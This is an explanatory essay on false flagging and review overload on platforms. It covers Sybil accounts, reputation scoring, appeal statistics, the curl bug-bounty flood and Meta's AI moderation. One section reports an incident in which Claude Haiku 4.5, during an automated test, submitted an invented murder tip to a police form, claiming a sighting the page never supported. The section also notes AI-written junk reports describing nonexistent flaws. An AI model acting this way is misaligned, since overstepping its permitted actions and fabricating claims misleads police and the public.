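A fee is likely to drive honest users away long before it deters attackers, because attackers earn something from a flag and honest users earn nothing. A customer reportedly paid OBN, a seller of Instagram bans, $3,000 to remove one account. If the removal took 30 flags and the platform then closed every account that flagged, the fee would have to exceed $100 per account for the seller to lose money, and almost nobody would pay that much to report a stranger's post.

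Requiring identity documents instead of a fee excludes a different group. A Vietnamese dissident may have good reasons not to give a platform her passport, while many members of E47 used their own names and photographs and would have passed the check. Document checks work well against one person with 1,000 accounts, but when 1,000 people are proud of what they are doing, the checks only exclude some of the targets' defenders.

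### Stockpiled accounts

Account age seems a fairer test, because honest people lose nothing by waiting. X requires Community Notes contributors to have accounts at least six months old, and Meta has a similar rule. The requirement delays attackers only if they have to open new accounts.

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that. The company disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan, that had done almost nothing since registration. Meta believes somebody used software to create them in bursts, then stored them so they would look old and legitimate. It thinks one group probably created the accounts for others to use, though it could not rule out that a single operator created and used them.

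Meta describes the accounts as stock for scams and does not connect them with false flagging, but a buyer could use an aged account for either. At 30 flags per post, 575,000 accounts could reach the threshold on more than 19,000 posts without any account flagging twice. Buyers would avoid the six-month wait for a slightly higher price, because the seller has already waited.

Dormant accounts are also hard to find. Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, write that social networks detect fakes with machine learning and by analysing the connections between accounts. An account with no posts and no friends gives such software little to analyse. Meta caught these accounts partly through unusual signals at registration and partly through their names, which a program had apparently assembled from Hindi letters without regard for the language.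 Some names were a single consonant repeated. A more careful seller would fix the names, so the accounts Meta found may be the worst-made on the market.

A site can require a record of activity as well as a minimum account age, as Wikipedia does with its 500-edit rule. A dormant account would fail that test. A site can also count devices. In a separate fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, Meta found a small number of devices connected to a disproportionate number of accounts. If a platform treated all the accounts on one device as one flagger, a seller would have to buy phones as well as accounts. Families and internet cafés share devices, so the rule would undercount some honest people, but losing a few honest flags does much less harm than closing those people's accounts.

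### Facebook's score for people who flag news

A platform can weight an account's reports by how reliable the account has been, without knowing who owns it. In August 2018 Facebook confirmed that it gave users who reported false news a score between zero and one. AFP's *Facebook flags users who try to 'game' fact-checking effort* (2018) explains that the score depended partly on how often a person reported stories as fake that fact-checkers had found accurate. Doing so repeatedly pushed the score towards zero. Facebook used the score as one of many signals to decide which flagged posts fact-checkers saw first.

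Tessa Lyons, who managed Facebook's work on misinformation, told The Washington Post why the company rated its users' trustworthiness. She said people often reported a story as false because they disagreed with its premise or wanted to hurt a particular publisher. The interview was reprinted in South China Morning Post's *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*. Facebook objected to The Washington Post's description of a "reputation score" and said it had no single rating of anyone's overall trustworthiness.

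The narrower use was better because someone who reports news badly may still be right about spam, and because an error in the score changed only the order of a queue. Comparing flags with fact-checkers' verdicts also made the score harder to fake than comparing them with other users' flags. But a false flag could not count against its sender if no fact-checker looked at it. Facebook does not appear to have published any test of how well the score worked.

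Facebook users could not look up their own reliability scores, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is using a reliability score to stamp out trolls*. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, criticises many reputation systems for relying on such secrecy, on avoiding high stakes, or on side information about who is malicious. Secrecy is a weak defence against anyone with many accounts, who can try different behaviour on each and see what happens. An honest user with one account can't experiment this way and may never learn that her reports are being ignored.

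### Learning who flags accurately

Tschiatschek and colleagues developed a fuller version of the same idea. Their program, Detective, separately estimates how likely each user is to flag a false story and how likely they are to leave a true one alone. Experts check a few stories each day, and the program uses each verdict to update its estimates for every user who saw that story.

The estimates then determine how much weight each flag gets. Suppose a user labels 90% of stories correctly, whether they are true or false. A flag from this user is nine times as likely on a false story as on a true one, so it multiplies the odds that the story is false by nine. A flag from a user who is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged. A flag from a user who is wrong 90% of the time divides the odds by nine, so it is as informative as one from a user who is right 90% of the time. This is how Detective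 could handle a hostile majority in simulation.

The program must also select which stories to send to the experts. If it always picks the stories that look most suspicious on current estimates, it can fail to identify its best users. Tschiatschek and colleagues give an example with two people. One is known to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The other is either always right or always wrong, but it isn't yet known which. If the program keeps relying on the first person, it may never send the experts the stories that would show whether the second is reliable.

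Detective avoids this by adding randomness. For each user, it draws an accuracy at random from the range that fits the person's record, then picks stories as if the draws were correct. The draws vary little for a user with a long record, but a newcomer's is sometimes high enough to get a story checked, and the verdict shows whether the newcomer was right. In a simplified setting, the researchers proved that the program's average shortfall, compared with one that knows everybody's true accuracy, shrinks towards zero over time, though the proof allows for very slow learning when there are many users. In their simulations, with about 25 new stories and five expert checks a round, 100 rounds were enough.

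The simulated users never changed their behaviour, and this matters more than the speed. Take a simpler score,

estimated accuracy = (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2)

which starts a newcomer at 50%. An attacker who flags 18 obvious spam posts correctly reaches 95%. He then falsely flags the critic he was after all along, and if a reviewer catches it, his score drops to 19/21, or about 90%. He would need 17 more caught lies to return to a newcomer's 50%.

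Skill may also be rarer than the method assumes. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a study of LinkedIn data by David Freeman, which found that only a few users were good at spotting fake accounts and stayed good at it. Most people's scores on such a task would therefore mostly reflect luck.

### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) addresses attackers who build a good reputation in order to exploit it later. Recommender systems predict how much a person will like a film or a book from other people's ratings. Whenever somebody rates an item, Resnick and Sami's algorithm records how much the rating changed the prediction. When the person receiving the recommendation later rates the item too, the algorithm calculates whether the earlier rating made the prediction more or less accurate.

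Each rater can then do only as much harm as the good they have already done, plus a small starting allowance:

largest possible harm on the next item ≤ net good so far + c/n

Here n is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand and c is the total damage it will tolerate. With c = 1 and n = 100, each new account can add at most 0.01 to the total prediction error. If an account improves earlier predictions by 0.50, it can later do up to 0.51 of damage, for a net loss of 0.01. Under mild technical assumptions, an attacker with up to 100 accounts cannot do more than 1 unit of net damage, even if honest raters are a small minority. Someone who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

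The protection reduces honest newcomers' influence, because at first the system can't distinguish them from attackers. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most with the logarithm of n/c, and that, in the worst case, any system with the same guarantee must lose about that much. Preparing for 575,000 fake accounts instead of 100, with c still at 1, would therefore roughly triple the loss (ln 575,000 / ln 100 ≈ 2.9). The loss grows slowly with the number of fake accounts, but it has no upper limit. A system that had to withstand unlimited fake accounts would have to ignore everyone, so even the best reputation system still needs accounts to take some money or effort to create.

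The guarantee covers total error across all items, which makes it better suited to rating films than to moderating people. An attacker can improve 50 predictions about holiday photos, then use the reputation gained to get one journalist's account removed, without making the total error any worse. For decisions like that, a platform also needs to limit how much any group can affect a single item.

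Resnick and Sami also note that the algorithm counts only the immediate effect of a rating, so it misses one that does little now but distorts how the system processes later ratings. They consider this a greater danger in recommender systems than in markets, because the methods are well known and an attacker can work out the effect in advance. The algorithm also needs a later rating to judge each earlier one. In a flagging system, a reviewer's verdict would have to take the place of that later rating, and flags that nobody reviews would not add to a flagger's reputation.

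### When fake accounts can praise each other

Some systems have no verdicts to use, so they score people by who trusts whom. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in a similar way, using the links between them. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) examines when such scores can resist Sybil accounts.

Whether a reputation score can resist fake accounts depends on symmetry. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of trust between accounts, so swapping their names wouldn't change it. No symmetric score can guarantee that an attacker won't improve his rank by adding fake accounts, and according to Loiseau this holds even if he can add only one. The reason is easiest to see when he can add many, because he can then build a fake copy of the whole community, whose members trust each other in exactly the same pattern as the real ones. A symmetric score can't rank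 the real accounts above their copies.

Reputation systems can resist fake accounts by measuring trust from a chosen starting point, or seed. One method scores each account by the largest flow of trust that can reach it from the seed, like water through pipes. If honest members have given an attacker five units of trust in total, none of his fake accounts can score above five, however much they recommend each other. He might still improve his rank, for example by cutting off people whose trust reached them through him. Another method, PathRank, prevents this as well by ranking accounts by the shortest chain of trust from the seed, since inserting fake accounts into a chain only makes it longer.

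Capping each account's reputation doesn't cap the group's total. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that under the flow method every fake account can receive a little reputation, and the sum can grow without limit. In the example, 1,000 fake accounts with five units each would have 5,000 between them. A site that weighted votes by these scores and added them up would let the attacker decide the result. To prevent this, it would have to send all the votes through the pipes at the same time, so that the whole group shared the five units.

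If the platform picks the seed, it becomes a central authority again, and people close to its choice count for more. Nobody has that privilege if each user is their own seed, and Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls such full personalisation a necessary condition for a Sybil-proof system. But personal scores can't produce one public answer to whether a post should stay up. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that no reputation system can be general, free of any trusted party and resistant to Sybil accounts all at once. This is unproven, though it fits the earlier results well.

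### Averages, medians and caps

How a system combines ratings matters as much as how it weights them. Suppose 40 honest people rate a news source 0.8 out of 1 and ten hostile accounts rate it 0. The mean falls to 32/50, or 0.64, while the median (the middle rating) stays at 0.8. If the hostile accounts are new and the system gives new accounts a tenth of the normal weight, the weighted mean is 32/41, or about 0.78.

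Both defences look weaker once the attacker adapts. He can wait until his accounts reach full weight, or use 41 accounts to outnumber the honest raters.

| Method | 10 new accounts | 10 aged accounts | 41 new accounts | 41 aged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, newcomers at 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Median, newcomers at 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

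An attacker can get around the weights by using aged accounts, and can shift the median by using enough accounts. If a system uses both defences, an attacker would need more than 400 new accounts to control the result but only 41 aged ones, which is why a market in old accounts is such a problem.

The median does well here partly because the honest raters all agree. If their ratings were spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, ten hostile zeros would lower the median from 0.8 to 0.75, which is still tolerable. The median is weakest for divisive sources, which are also the most likely targets. Suppose 21 honest people rate a source 1 and 19 rate it 0, so the median is 1. Three hostile zeros would lower the median to 0, but the mean would fall only from about 0.53 to 0.49.

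A site can instead cap how far any one account can move the score. With a cap of 0.005, ten hostile accounts could lower a score of 0.8 by at most 0.05, to 0.75, and 41 could lower it to about 0.6. The score falls steadily rather than collapsing suddenly like the median, so staff have more time to notice.

All these methods also slow honest corrections. If a new owner fills a respected newspaper with invented stories, and 40 honest newcomers rate it 0, the weighted mean falls only to 32/44, or 0.73, and the median with the same weights doesn't move. Under the cap, it would take 100 honest people to bring the score from 0.8 to 0.3. Giving recent ratings more weight would speed up both honest corrections and attacks.

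### Minorities who are right

The main objection to reputation scores is that they can penalise people for being right when most others are wrong. Suppose five nurses and 95 other people rate ten popular articles that each give a dangerous dose of a medicine. The nurses rate them badly and everyone else rates them well. A system that scores people by agreement with the majority will count the nurses as wrong ten times, so their warning on an eleventh article will carry less weight. X's filter for unreliable raters has a similar weakness, because it scores raters against decisions that the raters themselves produced.

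Rewarding agreement also gives people a reason to hide what they know. In an example from Loiseau's lectures, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has just had a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably bad, with a chance of about 79%. But the next buyer is still slightly more likely to report a good experience than a bad one:

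0.21 × 0.85 + 0.79 × 0.45 ≈ 54%

If the site rewards agreement, the unhappy buyer does best to report that she was happy.

Economists have a partial remedy called peer prediction. The site uses each report to calculate how likely another buyer is to report a good experience, and rewards people according to how accurate that forecast is. In the example, an honest "bad" report produces a forecast of 54% and a false "good" one produces 71%. Since 54% is the true chance, the buyer can expect the highest reward from reporting honestly, if the other buyers are honest too. The system is also stable if everyone says "good" regardless of their experience, or if everyone says "bad". Loiseau considers those outcomes less likely, but an organised group could easily agree on one of them.

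Spot checks avoid the problem by scoring people only on items for which reviewers have settled the correct answer, so agreement with the majority doesn't count. On the medicine articles, a pharmacist's verdict would raise the nurses' scores and lower everyone else's. Ten checks are enough to separate most accurate people from guessers. If the site requires eight correct answers out of ten, someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 93% chance of passing, and someone who guesses has about a 5% chance.

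The checks must look like ordinary items, or an attacker will answer them honestly and lie elsewhere. Even hidden checks seldom catch someone who lies only once. If reviewers check a random 5% of flags, they have a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 false flags, but only a 5% chance of catching a single false flag. It therefore makes sense to check more often when a flag would decide something important. Spot checks also need an answer that reviewers can establish, such as the correct dose of a medicine, rather than whether a film is offensive. If the reviewers share the majority's mistake, they will also judge the nurses to be wrong.

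Scoring people separately by subject helps protect minorities and limit sleepers. A nurse with odd opinions about football keeps her score on medicine, and an attacker who built a good record on spam can't use it on politics. However, each score then rests on less evidence. Someone with 30 checked flags across ten subjects has about three in each, and one in eight people guessing at random would get all three right. A site could start each new subject from the person's overall record and adjust it as verdicts arrive, although that would give sleepers back part of their advantage.

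Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist and none has to be the majority. The protocol is for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another, where each group can act on its own judgement. It would suit a chatbot that kept a separate source ranking for each user. It is harder to apply to a flagged post, because the platform must either remove the post for everyone or leave it up.

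## Human review, delay and appeal

Reputation scores only work if somebody decides which flags were right. A reviewer can do this before or after the platform acts on a flag, and the order matters a great deal to the person flagged. If the platform automatically removes a post once it gets enough flags, a person reviews it later, if at all. If flags only trigger a review, ten false flags waste a reviewer's time, but the post stays up unless the reviewer makes a mistake. Valve handles review bombing this way. Its software alerts staff, who decide whether to exclude the reviews.

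Human review can take a long time, and the operator has to decide what happens to the post while it waits.

### While a review is pending

A platform can leave a flagged post up, remove it, or limit it, for example by no longer recommending it to strangers.

| Action during the review | If the flag is false | If the flag is true |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | The author loses nothing | People keep seeing the post, and a threat or an intimate image can do permanent harm |
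| Limit it | The author loses part of the audience, often without knowing | Fewer people see the post, but some can still copy it or act on it |
| Remove it | The author loses the whole audience, and news may be stale by the time it returns | The harm stops, apart from copies elsewhere |

Limiting a flagged post's reach during review is often a worse choice than the better of the two alternatives, leaving it up or removing it. Suppose that showing a harmful post during the review does four times as much damage as hiding a harmless one, and that p is the chance that the flag is true. Leaving the post up then does average damage of 4p and removing it does 1 − p, so removal is better once p passes 20%. A limit that halved both the harm and the value of the post would do average damage exactly halfway between the two, so it would never be the best choice.

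A limit is worth using only if it prevents more harm than value. If it stopped 80% of the harm and 40% of the value, its average cost would be

0.2 × 4p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.4p

and limiting would be best whenever p lay between about 11% and 43%. Stopping recommendations might fit that description for a false rumour, which does much of its damage among strangers. It would be a poor response to a threat against a named person, because the author's own followers may be the likeliest to carry it out.

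False flags distort this calculation by skewing the estimate of p. If an operator estimates p from the number of flags, one person with ten accounts can get a post removed that would otherwise have stayed up.

### When reviewers fall behind

A team that can read 1,000 reports a day copes easily with 800 honest ones. If an attacker adds 5,000 false reports a day, the backlog grows by

800 + 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,800

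reports a day. After ten days 48,000 reports are waiting, so if staff read them in order of arrival, someone who then reports a death threat will wait 48 days. Even if the attack stops at that point, the team has room for only 200 extra reports a day and needs another 240 days to clear the pile. The attacker can do all this without fooling a single reviewer.

If staff read each day's reports in random order, they would reach some honest ones immediately, but only about 138 of the 800. They can do much better by starting with reports from people who have a good record. If 600 of the honest reports come from such people, and the attacker's accounts are all new, staff can read those 600 and then 400 chosen at random from the newcomers' reports. That would include about 615 honest reports.

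The method disadvantages honest newcomers, whose reports have a one-in-13 chance of being read that day. These newcomers may include people whom a mob has just begun to harass and who have never reported anything before. The method also fails if the attacker's accounts have built up good records. If trusted accounts send 500 false reports, the trusted queue alone holds 1,100 reports, and staff never reach the newcomers' reports unless they reserve places for them.

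Grouping duplicates is fairer because it doesn't depend on who is complaining. If the 5,000 false reports concern 50 posts and the 800 honest ones concern 500, reviewers have only 550 posts to judge each day. They should still be able to see the separate reports, since one complaint among 100 may contain the evidence. An attacker can defeat grouping by reporting 5,000 different posts once each, which is a weak way to target one journalist but buries honest reports just as well.

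Random sampling helps when staff suspect a whole batch. Suppose all the false reports are in a batch of 5,000 from accounts opened in the same week, and reviewers read 100 of the batch at random and find that two are honest. The batch then probably contains between a dozen and about 350 honest reports, or 0.2% to 7%. This justifies moving the batch to the back of the queue, but not deleting it.

Sorting by urgency is harder, because the person reporting usually chooses the label. LWN, a news site about free software, quotes a complaint about people who hunt for software flaws: "every report is labeled critical."

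### The flood of reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet with perhaps 30 billion installations, used to pay a reward, or bug bounty, for reports of security flaws. During 2025 and early 2026 they received more and more junk reports written with AI, many of which described flaws that didn't exist. The senders apparently wanted the reward and had no quarrel with curl, but somebody still had to check each claim. The maintainers announced the end of the bounty in late January 2026 and shut it down on 1 February, as curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), recounts in *High-Quality Chaos*.

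Stenberg had already tried milder measures, according to LWN. He added a question to the form asking whether the sender had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them worked to some degree.

The junk reports may have stopped because the reward ended, but there are other possible explanations. The maintainers had also moved their reporting from HackerOne, a site for handling security reports, to GitHub, which might have confused the people sending junk. They went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a reward, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl security moves again*, and the junk did not return, so the change of site was probably not the main reason. AI models were also improving over the same months, and better models may have invented fewer flaws.

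The overload got worse anyway. By May the maintainers were receiving more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. These reports were far better than the old ones, and each took work. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg describes spending almost all his days checking claims, writing fixes and explaining the flaws to the public. Halfway through one release cycle, his team had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. A penalty for false reports would not have helped, because most of the reports were worth reading.

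In July 2026 the maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls it "possibly our best project decision in a long while". He received one report by private email and ignored it. The maintainers feared they would be overwhelmed with reports when they reopened, but Stenberg's weekly update of 8 August 2026 records seven in the first week, one of which described a real, low-severity flaw.

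The break helped the maintainers a lot and did little visible harm, though Stenberg acknowledged that he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained an advantage. A longer closure would be risky. That autumn the team received a report of a flaw serious enough that they brought their next release forward to 14 October. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that they had rated "high", according to Stenberg (2026). If the same report had arrived at the start of July, it might have sat unread for a month.

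### A false murder tip

An AI model can also send a false report. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out, and one of those pages had a police tip form.

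Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company admitting that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description of the killer.

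The tip did little damage because submitting the form could only prompt someone to look into it. It was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. They learned of it nearly 12 weeks later, when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

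The spam label offers limited reassurance because a nervous witness might write a similarly short, vague message, which the same filter could easily discard. The threat of a penalty for false tips would not have prevented this message, since nobody at Anthropic intended to send a false tip.

### AI reviewers at Meta

AI could also read the reports, which would end the shortage of reviewers if its judgements were good enough. In March 2026 Meta announced a larger role for AI in banning accounts and hearing appeals. It has since cut thousands of jobs, including those of some employees who used to make these decisions, Constantin reports. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

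Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March Meta accused her of fraud and deception. A week later it rejected her appeal and told her it would permanently delete all her information and she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but had no success until The New York Times intervened.

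Permanent deletion leaves Meta unable to correct a mistaken removal. Keeping a hidden copy until no further appeal is possible would avoid this with little downside.

Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts The New York Times asked about. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames those bans on the new tools. But the 13% figure is hard to interpret without knowing which mistakes Meta counted. The complaints don't measure accuracy well either, because people whom Meta treated correctly have little reason to sign a petition.

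Even if the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes, the appeals process may matter more than that difference. If human reviewers wrongly banned 5% of 10,000 innocent accounts that somebody had reported, they would ban 500, and the AI would ban 435. If other people then heard the 500 appeals, with the same error rate but making their mistakes independently, only 25 innocent accounts would stay banned. If the 435 had to appeal to the same AI with the same information, it would probably repeat most of its decisions, leaving hundreds banned. Human reviewers also share training and prejudices, so 25 is optimistic, but even if their mistakes overlapped a good deal, human appeals would still leave fewer innocent accounts banned.

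### The Oversight Board's case on a disabled account

In June 2026, the Oversight Board wrote in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, its first decision on a permanently disabled account, that appeals are not effective if they "run the same decision through the same automated process". The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons, and human review to take priority in borderline cases.

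The Board based its concerns about appeals largely on more than 750 public comments, most of them from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation, and some said it had rejected their appeals within moments. Comments closed on 3 February 2026, before Meta announced a larger role for AI, so they only cover earlier bans. The Board treated the comments as anecdotal, and they can't show how often Meta gets bans wrong.

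The ban under review was correct but came too late. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated the matter twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed a post that called her a "whore". It identified the threats and disabled the account only after the second escalation.

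The Board upheld the ban, but noted that a user without the journalist's personal contacts would have had no recourse. Overload and poor triage have the same effect here as a successful attack, because a true report goes unread. Some victims of false reports have also relied on personal contacts to get their accounts back.

The case also showed how few intermediate penalties Instagram has. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but those restrictions only blocked live broadcasts, and the threats were in ordinary posts. The Board suggested making an offending account read-only for a set period instead. This would also do less harm when the reports against an account are disputed, because the owner would keep her contacts and old posts. It could still silence a protester on the weekend of a major protest, so a platform would need better grounds than a large number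 of flags.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board set out principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations. But MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* describes one principle, a dashboard showing users their violations and appeals, as a recommendation, and quotes Meta promising to review "the recommendations". The distinction matters because Meta has to respond to formal recommendations within 60 days. The Board expects to issue some in later account cases.

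### How often appeals succeed

The European Union has the most data on appeals. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets users challenge a moderation decision through the platform's own complaint system, and Article 21 lets them take a dispute to an independent body. In February 2026 the European Commission reported that platforms had reversed about 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million decisions users had challenged internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates that in the second half of 2025 very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved, or 39%. The platforms report these figures themselves, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total.

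A reversal rate covers only the decisions that were appealed, so a rate of 39% doesn't mean that 39% of all decisions were wrong. In an invented example, a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. Users appeal 50 of the mistaken removals and 50 of the 900 correct ones. If the platform judges every appeal correctly, the reversal rate is 50%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. The other 50 mistaken removals aren't counted because nobody appealed them. A low reversal rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the first decisions were good or that the appeals were reviewed carelessly.

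Independent bodies remove the second problem, since the platform no longer judges itself. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and could consider about half of them. The table gives its results for disputes where it saw the content, using figures from its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Platform's decision | Cases decided | Overturned |
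|---|---|---|
| Left a reported post up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |

Practised complainants submitted much of the largest group of disputes, those about posts left up. Three organisations that campaign against hatred or work on online safety and the media submitted more than 1,000 of these disputes and won 68% of them. They know the rules and can choose strong cases, so the 63% figure is a poor guide to the average report that a platform rejects.

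Platforms also influence which cases get a proper hearing, because the Centre relies on them to supply the disputed content. In 7,378 further disputes it never received the content and decided for the user by default. Counting those decisions as wins would raise users' success rate to 88%, but that figure would be meaningless because nobody had looked at the posts. The problem is worst for suspended accounts, where Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about Facebook and Instagram. If Meta supplied content more often in cases it expected to win, the 35% would understate its errors.

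Platforms sometimes have a reason for withholding material. YouTube told Courthouse News that it could not share users' data until the Centre had put privacy safeguards in place. YouTube has since signed an agreement and begun to supply content. The Centre says that when an account has been suspended, platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, even if the user has provided everything needed to identify it.

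Winning a dispute often changes little because the Centre's decisions are not binding. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that they have carried out. The Centre took an average of 65 days to decide a dispute, which is far too slow for somebody documenting a protest. It also can't accept disputes about copyright, impersonation, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Attackers used copyright complaints in Albania and impersonation complaints in Vietnam, so people in the European Union who lose accounts to such complaints need a different route.

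### Notice, public records and penalties

To contest a false report, an account owner has to know what it alleged. Under the Oversight Board's principles, platforms would tell users which rule they broke, how much automation was involved, and whether a government had asked for the review. Permanently banned users would still be able to see the reasons and appeal. A notice that identifies the post and the alleged violation lets the owner respond with evidence, such as the original video file.

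The notice shouldn't normally name the person who complained. The journalist in the Oversight Board's case said that the account holder had stalked her offline, and telling him who had reported him could have put her in more danger. Staff can check a complainant's record without showing it to the target. Warning the target before acting is sensible when the dispute is about copyright or tone, but makes little sense when there is a credible threat, because the delay may be dangerous.

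Public records let outsiders check the reviewers' work. Stenberg wants every security report to curl to start private, so that criminals don't learn of a flaw before it is fixed. Once the team has dealt with the report, he wants it made public, whether it was right or wrong. He objected to GitHub partly because he couldn't publish invalid reports there. A social media platform couldn't publish complaints about private individuals in the same way, but it could publish how many accounts reported each removed post, whether a person reviewed it, and how the appeal ended. The European Union's public database leaves out the number of reports.

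Such records would also help attackers learn which complaints work. Publishing totals after a delay, rather than a live record of each case, would reveal less to attackers but would also make individual mistakes harder to find.

Penalties for false reports have a more direct cost, because reviewers make mistakes about honest people too. If they wrongly reject one true report in ten, somebody who files 20 true reports has an

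1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

chance of at least one rejection. A rule that punished a single rejected report would therefore hit almost every active volunteer. A rule that applied only after 20 reports, with more than half of them rejected, would hit fewer than one in a million such people, assuming that the mistakes were independent. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act takes a similar approach by considering the number and share of unfounded notices.

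The safer rule is also easier to avoid. An attacker who uses each account for one false report never reaches 20, and a banned attacker can return under another name, as Stenberg found. People who keep one account for years have the most to lose from a ban, and many of them already stop reporting when platforms ignore them. For a first offence, a platform could move the person's next few reports further down the queue. This does less harm if the reviewer was wrong, and a later correct report can undo it.
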